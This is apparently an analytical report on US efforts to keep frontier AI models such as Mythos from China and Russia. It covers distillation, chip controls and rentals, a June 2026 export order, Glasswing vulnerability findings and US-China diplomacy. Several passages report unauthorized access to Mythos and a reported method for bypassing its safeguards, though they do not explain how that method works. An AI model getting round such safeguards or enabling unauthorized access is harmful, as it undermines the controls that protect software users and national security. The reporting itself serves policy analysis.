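Company rules are also meant to prevent distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories distill American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's abilities with fake accounts and innocuous-looking questions (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). The White House had called such practices "unacceptable" in an April memo.

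Chinese state media disagree about how much the country's AI depends on American models. Science and Technology Daily disputed that it depends heavily on them, but Anthropic cites an article in another state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese laboratories rely. Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that saves laboratories from building their own supply of training data.

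Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the best evidence is in Anthropic's customer records. A Chinese model's resemblance to Claude in its writing is weak evidence, because the internet contains a lot of Claude's writing and any lab may have trained on it.

Distillation can transfer a good deal of ability. DeepSeek used its R1 model, published in January 2025, to prepare about 800,000 training examples for a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without those examples, the model solved only 47%.

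DeepSeek, however, owned the stronger model and could use all of its written reasoning. American companies usually hide most of their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so someone copying Claude has less to learn from. Solving mathematics problems is also probably easier to learn from examples than carrying out a long attack on a network, where the model has to react to what it finds.

A laboratory can't start distilling a stronger model until it can use that model, so the copy always comes later. The laboratory also needs chips to train the copy, and Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would therefore make distillation harder too.

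### Selected partners

Restricting a model to selected partners should protect it from distillation better than filters do. Anthropic knows every organisation with access, and thousands of new accounts would stand out. But an attacker who compromised a partner's account could still reach the model.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen. According to AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge, the group met on the chat service Discord and had access for two weeks before losing it.

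Neither report links the group to China or Russia. But if a few forum members could get in, a well-funded intelligence agency probably could too, and it would have more reason to keep quiet about it.

Adding partners protects more of the world's software, but it also raises the risk that one of them will leak access. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner had a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40%. With 200, roughly the number Anthropic had chosen by June, it would be about 87%.

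Anthropic could end this leak because the intruders were using a model on servers they did not control. If a foreign agency stole the weights instead, Anthropic could not take them back.

### The export order of June 2026

The Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June by sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter had two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China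 and Russia.

Both grounds concern exports, and it was far from obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything, since the model's weights stay on the server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the department, still held that view in June. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," he told Osmonbekov. An API is the interface through which customers' programs send requests.

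The letter was also new in that it seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule had covered only model weights, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce even that. The letter also required a licence for foreigners everywhere, although the regulation on military intelligence is tied to specific countries. Mayer Brown thinks the department had a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

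An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The department lifted the order before a court ruled on this.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no quick way to check nationality. Internet companies usually restrict access by location, but the order applied by nationality, so it barred a German engineer in Boston and allowed an American in Berlin. Each user admitted by mistake could have been an illegal export. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the sudden loss frustrated security and technology customers. For two weeks the order kept the models from Chinese users more completely than company rules ever had, but only because the models were off for everyone.

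The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to an unnamed source in ChinaTechNews' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The narrower requirement was easier to enforce, because Anthropic can check an account's organisation much more easily than its user's nationality. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick lifted the rest of the order on 30 June.

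The November chip rule has since formally deleted the 2025 export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster explains, so the government has one fewer tool for controlling models. The department could send another letter like June's, but its authority to do so is still doubtful. China's exclusion from American models therefore depends mostly on the companies' own decisions.

### Whether a Chinese group had used Mythos

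The government may have had another reason for the June order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report, cited one unnamed person who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), Semafor also reported that the government suspected the group of bypassing the safeguards with the same method that Amazon's researchers had found. Semafor could not say how officials came to suspect this or what evidence they had.

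An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. The security news site CyberMaterial reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, did not mention China in his public statements on the restrictions. He emphasised the risk that users could bypass the safeguards, according to AInauten's short news summary *China may have accessed Mythos*. This matches PBS's account that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned White House officials about the bypass on the day of the order.

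The government could have kept quiet to protect its intelligence sources, so Sacks's silence doesn't disprove the report. But the way the order ended fits the public explanation somewhat better. Fable 5 returned after Anthropic added a filter against the bypass, which would have been a weak response to a foreign group known to have got into Mythos 5 itself. Mythos 5 returned first to vetted American organisations, which would fit either explanation. One anonymous source has described suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but nobody has confirmed it in public.

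### Renting chips in other countries

A laboratory without access to American models can still build its own if it has enough chips. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent abroad the chips that they could not buy. A Shanghai start-up called INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

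Some Chinese companies may also have bought advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad without the required licences. Quartz (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance in May on such purchases. The bureau said the licence requirement had existed since 2023, but the administration's decision not to enforce the January 2025 rule had left buyers room to doubt it.

The November rule targets rentals by controlling shipments of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence when they know that a data centre will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a standard for comparison, has about 15,800 units, so a data centre reaches the threshold with roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. INF Tech's rental was several times the threshold.

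If data centres are networked to work as one, the limit applies to their combined total, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a large training run among connected buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips. Centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Separately, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

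The rule still leaves several ways to rent chips. A few hundred chips can adapt an existing model, though not train a frontier one, and a company could rent below the limit at several unconnected sites. The "knowledge" test is also weak against a customer who uses a shell company, because the exporter may not know who ultimately rents the machines. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to fear losing future shipments.

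Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap. The Carnegie Endowment points out that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company is foreign-owned, so the bureau has few ways to control who uses them remotely. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to rent American chips in Virginia than in Malaysia.

The Remote Access Security Act would close much of this gap by letting the Commerce Department require licences for remote use. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden have introduced a Senate version. The *Fortune* opinion piece *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* criticises the present rule for licensing chip sales while ignoring who uses the chips. It recommends that the Senate pass the bill and add a duty for cloud companies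 to verify their customers. Without that duty, a cloud company could still unknowingly rent chips to a Chinese laboratory that uses another name.

The act would also give the government a firmer basis for an order like the one in June, because the government would clearly have the power to license remote use. It would still have to show that a model is an item covered by export law.

Washington may have left rentals alone for so long because they have advantages for the United States. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that they let the United States see what Chinese companies are doing, bring in money for American cloud companies, and give Chinese companies access that Washington can later withdraw. Smuggled chips have none of these advantages, since nobody outside China can monitor their use or turn them off.

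Enforcement may be the rule's greatest weakness, since the Bureau of Industry and Security has to police a rule that others wrote. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

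The Commerce Department's recent enforcement record is mixed. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American chips to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted its export-control bureau. The department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist on 23 November, after the affair became a public scandal.

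### How much computing power gets through

According to the *Fortune* piece, smuggled chips supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power and rented ones a quarter. The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own manufacturers, so smuggled chips could make up from about a fifth to more than half of the total.

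Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on dealers selling them in China. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's data centres held far fewer chips than it had imported. Many of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But smugglers try to avoid notice, so Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have detected only about a quarter of the trade. That assumption has a large effect on the result, and the evidence for it is thin.

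The one-quarter figure for rented chips is harder to trace. The *Fortune* piece attributes it to research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, but links to an *Economist* article. Other estimates are higher. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be adding more than 60% to China's own supply, which would make rentals about 38% of the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a similar share by counting chips from every source.

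| Source of China's AI computing power, as ChinaTalk estimates it | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |

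The one-third share for smuggled chips and the one-quarter share for rentals are shares of different totals, because Epoch AI counts only chips inside China. If rentals supply a quarter of all the computing power available to China, and smuggled chips supply a third of the rest, then each supplies a quarter of the total and together they supply half. ChinaTalk's figures also add up to about half, with more renting and less smuggling. Each share in the *Fortune* piece is therefore uncertain, but it is plausible that smuggling and rentals together supplied about half of the computing power available to China at the end of 2025.

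Chinese laboratories can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because sending data over long distances causes delays, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models abroad.

Chip smuggling into China has grown quickly. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, though the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%. Epoch AI thinks that smugglers brought in about three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, partly because they switched to more powerful chips.

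Chinese buyers get chips by several routes, so blocking one may not reduce the total much. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to identify purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the companies behind an importer of $4.6 billion in chips.

Washington has also loosened its own export controls. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Officials have since approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to companies including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to the *Fortune* piece. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100. If most of the approved chips are H200s and Nvidia delivers them all, they would give China more computing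 power than all the chips smuggled in through 2025, based on Epoch AI's central estimate.

### Whether delay is enough

Chatham House argues that tightening restrictions around valuable technology, whether models or chips, "will not fully prevent their proliferation", and the record supports this. Chatham House also argues that restricting a model just before release does not slow development of the next one, and that excluding allies' safety institutes leaves everyone knowing less about what the models can do.

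Supporters of restrictions can accept the first point, because they mostly want to delay China. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months and doesn't claim that China would never catch up. The American Action Forum, a think tank, recommends using export controls to slow China down. It cites the Cold War, when the United States and its allies jointly restricted technology sales to communist countries. Those controls delayed the countries but didn't stop them from getting the technology.

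Restrictions can cause delay even when they can be evaded. A laboratory that buys smuggled chips pays more for them, can't ask Nvidia to repair them and may lose its supplier at any time. One that uses Claude through false accounts has to open new ones when Anthropic closes them. These difficulties matter most to a laboratory building frontier models, which needs a large and steady supply of chips. They matter much less to someone who wants to use an American model for an afternoon to look for a flaw in a program.

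The delay that chip controls could cause depends heavily on enforcement. Rhodium Group estimates that strict action against smuggling and rentals, and an end to H200 sales, would raise American computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times what is available to Chinese companies. If Trump instead let Chinese customers rent chips through American cloud companies, the advantage would peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to 3 or 5 times by 2030. Rhodium Group expects an outcome between these two, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

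Even strict enforcement might not work for long. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the American advantage in 2030 is 17-fold if Chinese chipmakers struggle but only 5-fold if they do well. Controls might help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who can't buy from Nvidia. In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI by deepening the dependence that motivates it. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls, which suggests that it would have sought independence anyway. The controls could still have made it try harder.

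Chinese laboratories seem to be under more pressure now than in the spring. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, published in November, describes the US government and American AI companies moving against the methods these laboratories had long relied on. No model trained entirely under the new restrictions has come out yet, so the restrictions' effect on the lag is unknown.

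The delay also ends for everyone at once when a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Russian developers already build on Chinese models, so they would not need an American account or a frontier training run of their own. Washington can therefore deny Russia an ability only while Chinese companies lack it or keep it to themselves. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, which may have done more to limit Russian access to AI hacking tools than any American rule aimed at Russia.

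## What exclusion does to cyber defence

Exclusion from Mythos weakens a country's cyber defences, though probably less than IDC's analysts feared. When Mythos helps someone fix a program used worldwide, Chinese and Russian users can install the patch too, but they are worse off in the weeks before it comes out. They are also worse off with software that only they use, because nobody with access to Mythos is likely to check it.

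### From discovery to installation

Anthropic runs a public dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). When a model flags a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes a private report for the program's maintainers. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings instead. The maintainers write and release a fix, which protects only the users who install it.

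Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a timetable for disclosing flaws in open-source software, and in closed software that Anthropic has permission to examine. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or when a fix comes out, if that is sooner. It generally waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the full technical details. Reports sent in 2026 have a 90-day deadline.

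Suppose Mythos finds a serious flaw in an open-source library, a piece of shared code that banks in both countries use. The table is based on the assumption that the maintainers need two weeks to write a fix, the average Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Who is safe from this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Anthropic finds the flaw with Mythos | Almost nobody |
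| 1 February | After outside review, Anthropic tells the maintainers | Almost nobody |
| 15 February | The maintainers publish a fix | Anyone who installs it |
| 16 February | An American bank in Glasswing installs the fix | The American bank |
| 8 March | A Chinese bank installs its monthly updates | Both banks |
| 17 March | Anthropic publishes the technical details | Both banks |

Until 15 February, nearly every user of the library is exposed, in both the United States and China. The American bank has an advantage in those six weeks only if it learns of the flaw early enough to repair its own copy, for example by running Mythos on the library. The Chinese bank would have to find the flaw with a weaker model. IDC's analysts assumed that Glasswing members share what they find, but Anthropic's policy does not mention early warning for members.

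From 15 February both banks can get the same fix for free. But the fix also helps attackers, as Zhou Hongyi warned. The American bank is exposed to those attackers for a day and the Chinese bank for three weeks. An American hospital that installed updates monthly would be exposed for as long as the Chinese bank, so exclusion does not cause this part of the gap. Anthropic's delay in publishing the details protects slow users from unskilled attackers, but it protects them less from attackers whose AI models can work out the flaw from the fix.

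Now suppose the flaw is in office software that a Chinese company makes for provincial governments. Anthropic has no permission to examine it, and no Glasswing member uses it. Anyone who uses Mythos to search it for flaws is probably trying to break in. If a foreign intelligence agency got a copy and found the flaw on 4 January, it would tell nobody. If the manufacturer then found the flaw on its own on 1 June, the agency would have had nearly five months to use it.

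If the Chinese office system also contained the shared library, its manufacturer would have to add the February fix and send customers an update. Until then, the published fix would help attackers break into that system too.

*2025年中网络安全漏洞威胁态势研究报告* (2025), from the large Chinese security company QiAnXin, counts 218 flaws disclosed in Chinese-made software in the first half of 2025, notably in office systems and network devices. It counts 23,351 new flaws overall. The two figures may not cover the same range of products, but the first is surprisingly small for a country that makes so much software. Fewer people probably look for flaws in Chinese programs or publish what they find, though the programs could also contain fewer flaws.

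### What Mythos has helped to fix

Firefox is the best-documented case of Mythos protecting users everywhere. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the browser's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, which the developers fixed in a single release. They rated 180 of the 271 high severity, meaning that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Firefox users in China who install the release get the same protection as users in the United States.

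Mythos was only part of the reason for this success. Fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was working with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model. More than 100 people contributed code, far more than most open-source projects could find. Mozilla's engineers had also redesigned part of the browser after researchers repeatedly used one technique to escape its sandbox, the barrier that keeps malicious web pages from reaching the rest of the computer. Logs showed that the models tried the same technique many times and failed. A Chinese software company could make that kind of change without access to any American model.

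According to Anthropic, Glasswing's first 50 or so partner organisations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software within about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Chinese customers who still use the partners' products can get many of the fixes in ordinary updates. Beijing's policy of replacing foreign software may therefore unintentionally weaken China's cyber defences, because it moves users from programs that defenders check with Mythos to programs that only attackers might check with it. Beijing may still think the policy worthwhile, since a foreign supplier can withdraw its product.

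The results for open-source software are much weaker. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed on 2 November, 15 more than in early September. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

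These figures understate the repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's dashboard for the same day shows 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a fix, only 217 of which are marked "fixed" in the ledger. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), the dashboard had shown 421 in September, so it recorded 208 new fixes in two months. Neither count includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. The 629 fixed flaws are still only about 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to 680 projects.

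People can't check and repair flaws as fast as the models find them. By November Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376. The firms judged 94% of those to be real, but maintainers have judged the findings less favourably. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described real but minor ones. He had not yet decided on the other nine. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

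This backlog leaves American and Chinese users exposed to the same flaws, which makes membership of Glasswing less valuable than IDC supposed. It also gives Beijing reason to worry, because an American company now has a list of thousands of real, unrepaired flaws. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has shared the list with US intelligence agencies, but China has no way to check whether it has.

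Other people may be finding many of the same flaws. The ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, and VulnCheck had warned that the longer Anthropic held its findings, the more of them others would discover first. If that explains the increase, a Chinese security firm could probably find some of them too. But duplicates can also come from Anthropic's models reporting the same flaw twice, so the total doesn't show how many flaws outsiders had found. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. That claim and Stanislav Fort's test of smaller models both concern finding flaws, not carrying out long attacks.

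### Attacks so far

Attackers have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic has found. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to the company and found that attackers had exploited two of them (0.45%). One was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic reported these flaws so that maintainers could fix them. An intelligence agency that found a flaw with Mythos would keep it secret and try to use it undetected.

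Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute are better evidence of what a hostile user could do. In April the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in. The model did better with more computing power, up to the limit of the test, so a well-funded agency could probably get more out of it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed the simulated 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. The newer version also completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts, after the earlier version had failed every time.

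In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. A country's defences that are adequate against today's models could therefore be inadequate within a year.

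### How US agencies use Mythos

Nearly everything publicly known about US agencies' use of Mythos comes from unnamed sources. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two people saying that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview. The Defense Department, which oversees the agency, was then trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk". Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model, but noted that other organisations mostly used it to look for flaws in their own systems.

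In June, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic employees were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. TechSpot's summary of the same story adds that a person close to the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in China and Iran. It was unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in a live operation.

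These reports make it likely that the agency has at least prepared to use Mythos against foreign networks, but they don't show that it has used the model to break into a Chinese system.

### Access and basic security

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. They draw on research about "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets. AI makes the attackers these organisations face more capable, but the organisations can't adopt AI defences. A whole country could be in the same position if another government's export decision cut its defenders off from frontier AI.

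They also cite evidence that AI helps defenders. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for software flaws, found a critical one in the SQLite database engine that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. An IBM study found that breaches cost organisations over $2 million less on average if they made extensive use of AI and automation in security. Such organisations probably have better security in other ways too, so AI may not account for the whole saving.

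But Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger from losing access "prospective rather than immediate", because basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. In the Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but the hackers got into only a few of their targets. AI-run campaigns up to that point had relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. According to QiAnXin, only a minority of intrusions begin with a software flaw, though it gives the share as 20% in one sentence and 33% in the next.

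Basic precautions are less effective against a state with a supply of zero-days, but they can still limit the damage. According to Mozilla, an attacker usually needs several flaws to take over a computer through Firefox, because getting through each layer of protection takes a separate exploit. The AI Security Institute recommends regular updates, strict access controls and thorough logging, none of which requires a frontier model.

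The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the US government has concentrated on restricting access and neglected these precautions. The Washington think tank expected in June that an open model would match Mythos within a year, so restrictions would give defenders only a short time to prepare. Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have. Meanwhile, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American infrastructure.

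The Stimson Center doesn't show that the restrictions caused the proposed cuts, and a government could easily restrict Mythos and pay for better defences. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right. But the small number of open-source fixes supports its main argument, because after seven months those with privileged access had repaired little of the software that everyone shares. The argument is also useful to Beijing and Moscow, which could require government offices to install urgent fixes within a day without needing anything from Washington.

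### China's rule on reporting flaws

Glasswing members could reduce the harm to China by warning Chinese companies about software flaws before a fix is public, but a Chinese rule makes this risky. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, usually before a fix exists.

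The ministry passes the reports to the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. The team's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security and an army contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. In the shared library example, a Chinese company that learned of the flaw on 1 February would have to tell the government by 3 February, 12 days before the fix. Chinese state hackers could use that time to attack anyone else who used the library.

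Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and thought the rule was a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. Cary and Del Rosso also describe a separate Ministry of State Security database that receives at least 1,955 flaws a year from 151 Chinese security companies. They think the ministry almost certainly assesses each flaw for use in attacks.

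The rule's scope is also unclear. The Record summarises it as a duty on vendors. Cary and Del Rosso think it also covers flaws in products that a company only uses, and perhaps in any code the company examines. They cite Alibaba Cloud, which Chinese regulators punished in 2021 for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program that Alibaba does not own.

The rule, read literally, also applies to Glasswing members that sell in China, such as Apple and Microsoft. They would have to report, within two days, any flaw that Mythos finds in their products, so Beijing would benefit from the model without access to it. It is unclear whether they report every such flaw.

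The United States has no equivalent duty, and researchers there report flaws to companies voluntarily. Beijing may see little significance in this difference if the National Security Agency is itself using Mythos to look for flaws. But the Chinese rule gives foreign maintainers a good reason to leave Chinese companies out of any early warning, which makes the weeks before a fix more dangerous for those companies' customers.

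### Data that would settle the question

Anthropic could show how long a head start Glasswing members get. Its ledger already gives the date it recorded each finding and a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check the details when it publishes them. If Anthropic added the dates when members learned of each flaw and repaired their own systems, researchers could compare them with the date of the public fix. A typical head start of a few days would suggest that IDC exaggerated the danger to users of shared software, while one of two months would support its argument.

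Researchers could measure the effect of slow installation by scanning the internet for outdated versions of the same program after each fix. They should compare Chinese organisations with American ones outside Glasswing. If both take equally long to update, exclusion isn't delaying the Chinese ones.

The best test of how much Chinese companies need Mythos 5 to protect software used only in China would be to run it and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same Chinese products and count the serious flaws that only Mythos finds. Chinese manufacturers are unlikely to let Americans do this. A reasonable substitute would be to test both models on old versions of open-source programs with flaws discovered after the models were trained. If K3.1 Pro found nearly all the flaws that Mythos did, Chinese companies could protect their own software almost as well without Mythos.

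The fear of attack is the hardest to test, because the evidence is in the records of the Chinese teams that investigate break-ins. If zero-days, especially in Chinese-made software, have accounted for a growing share of intrusions since April, that would suggest foreign agencies are using models like Mythos to break in. Beijing has good reason to keep those records secret, since publishing them would reveal to the attackers which operations it had detected.

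## How Beijing has responded: bargaining, retaliation or self-reliance

Bessent expects an American lead to keep Beijing talking. The theory of the security dilemma suggests that Beijing will retaliate, and critics of export controls, such as Sun, think the controls push China to build its own technology faster. China's conduct since April 2026 partly supports each view. Beijing has held talks but made no known concession on AI, and the countermeasures it has announced respond to foreign sanctions, not to being denied a model. Its largest effort by far has gone into self-reliance, but much of that effort began before Mythos.

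Few of Beijing's actions are good evidence of how it has responded to exclusion from leading US AI models, because chip controls, sanctions and tariffs would have prompted most of them anyway.

### A request in Singapore

At a closed-door meeting in Singapore in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. The meeting, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was a Track 2 dialogue, an unofficial conversation that often prepares the way for formal talks between governments. News of the exchange alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which summarises the New York Times report that made it public in May.

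US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. That is plausible, because a Chinese scholar would be taking a risk by asking an American company for a tool with obvious uses in espionage unless someone in government knew. But people at Track 2 meetings do not speak for their governments, and they attend partly to try out unauthorised ideas. An approved request would also be hard to reconcile with the Chinese embassy's claim in April to know little about Mythos. If Beijing did approve the request, the unofficial setting let it learn Anthropic's answer without a public refusal.

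Of all China's actions, this request is the one that exclusion best explains, because neither a tariff nor a chip rule would lead someone to ask for Mythos. The episode supports only half of Bessent's argument. It shows that the United States had something at least one well-connected person in China wanted, but there is no report that the representative offered anything in return or that any American proposed terms. A lead gives leverage only if its holder is willing to trade, and Anthropic's rules did not allow a sale.

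### What the summits produced

Trump visited Beijing days after the Times report, and Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI in Washington. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced that the two countries would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also describes the channel as agreed. But *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed only to discuss a way of notifying each other, and quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saying that there were "no specific new AI developments".

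The two leaders probably agreed on a channel in principle and left the details for later. Xinhua's reference to a "next" round implies an earlier one, so the dialogue was not entirely new.

Neither Xi nor Trump accepted a limit on his own country's AI. In *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US*, Ruberry (2026) reports that Xi spoke at the White House of a shared "responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both men had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

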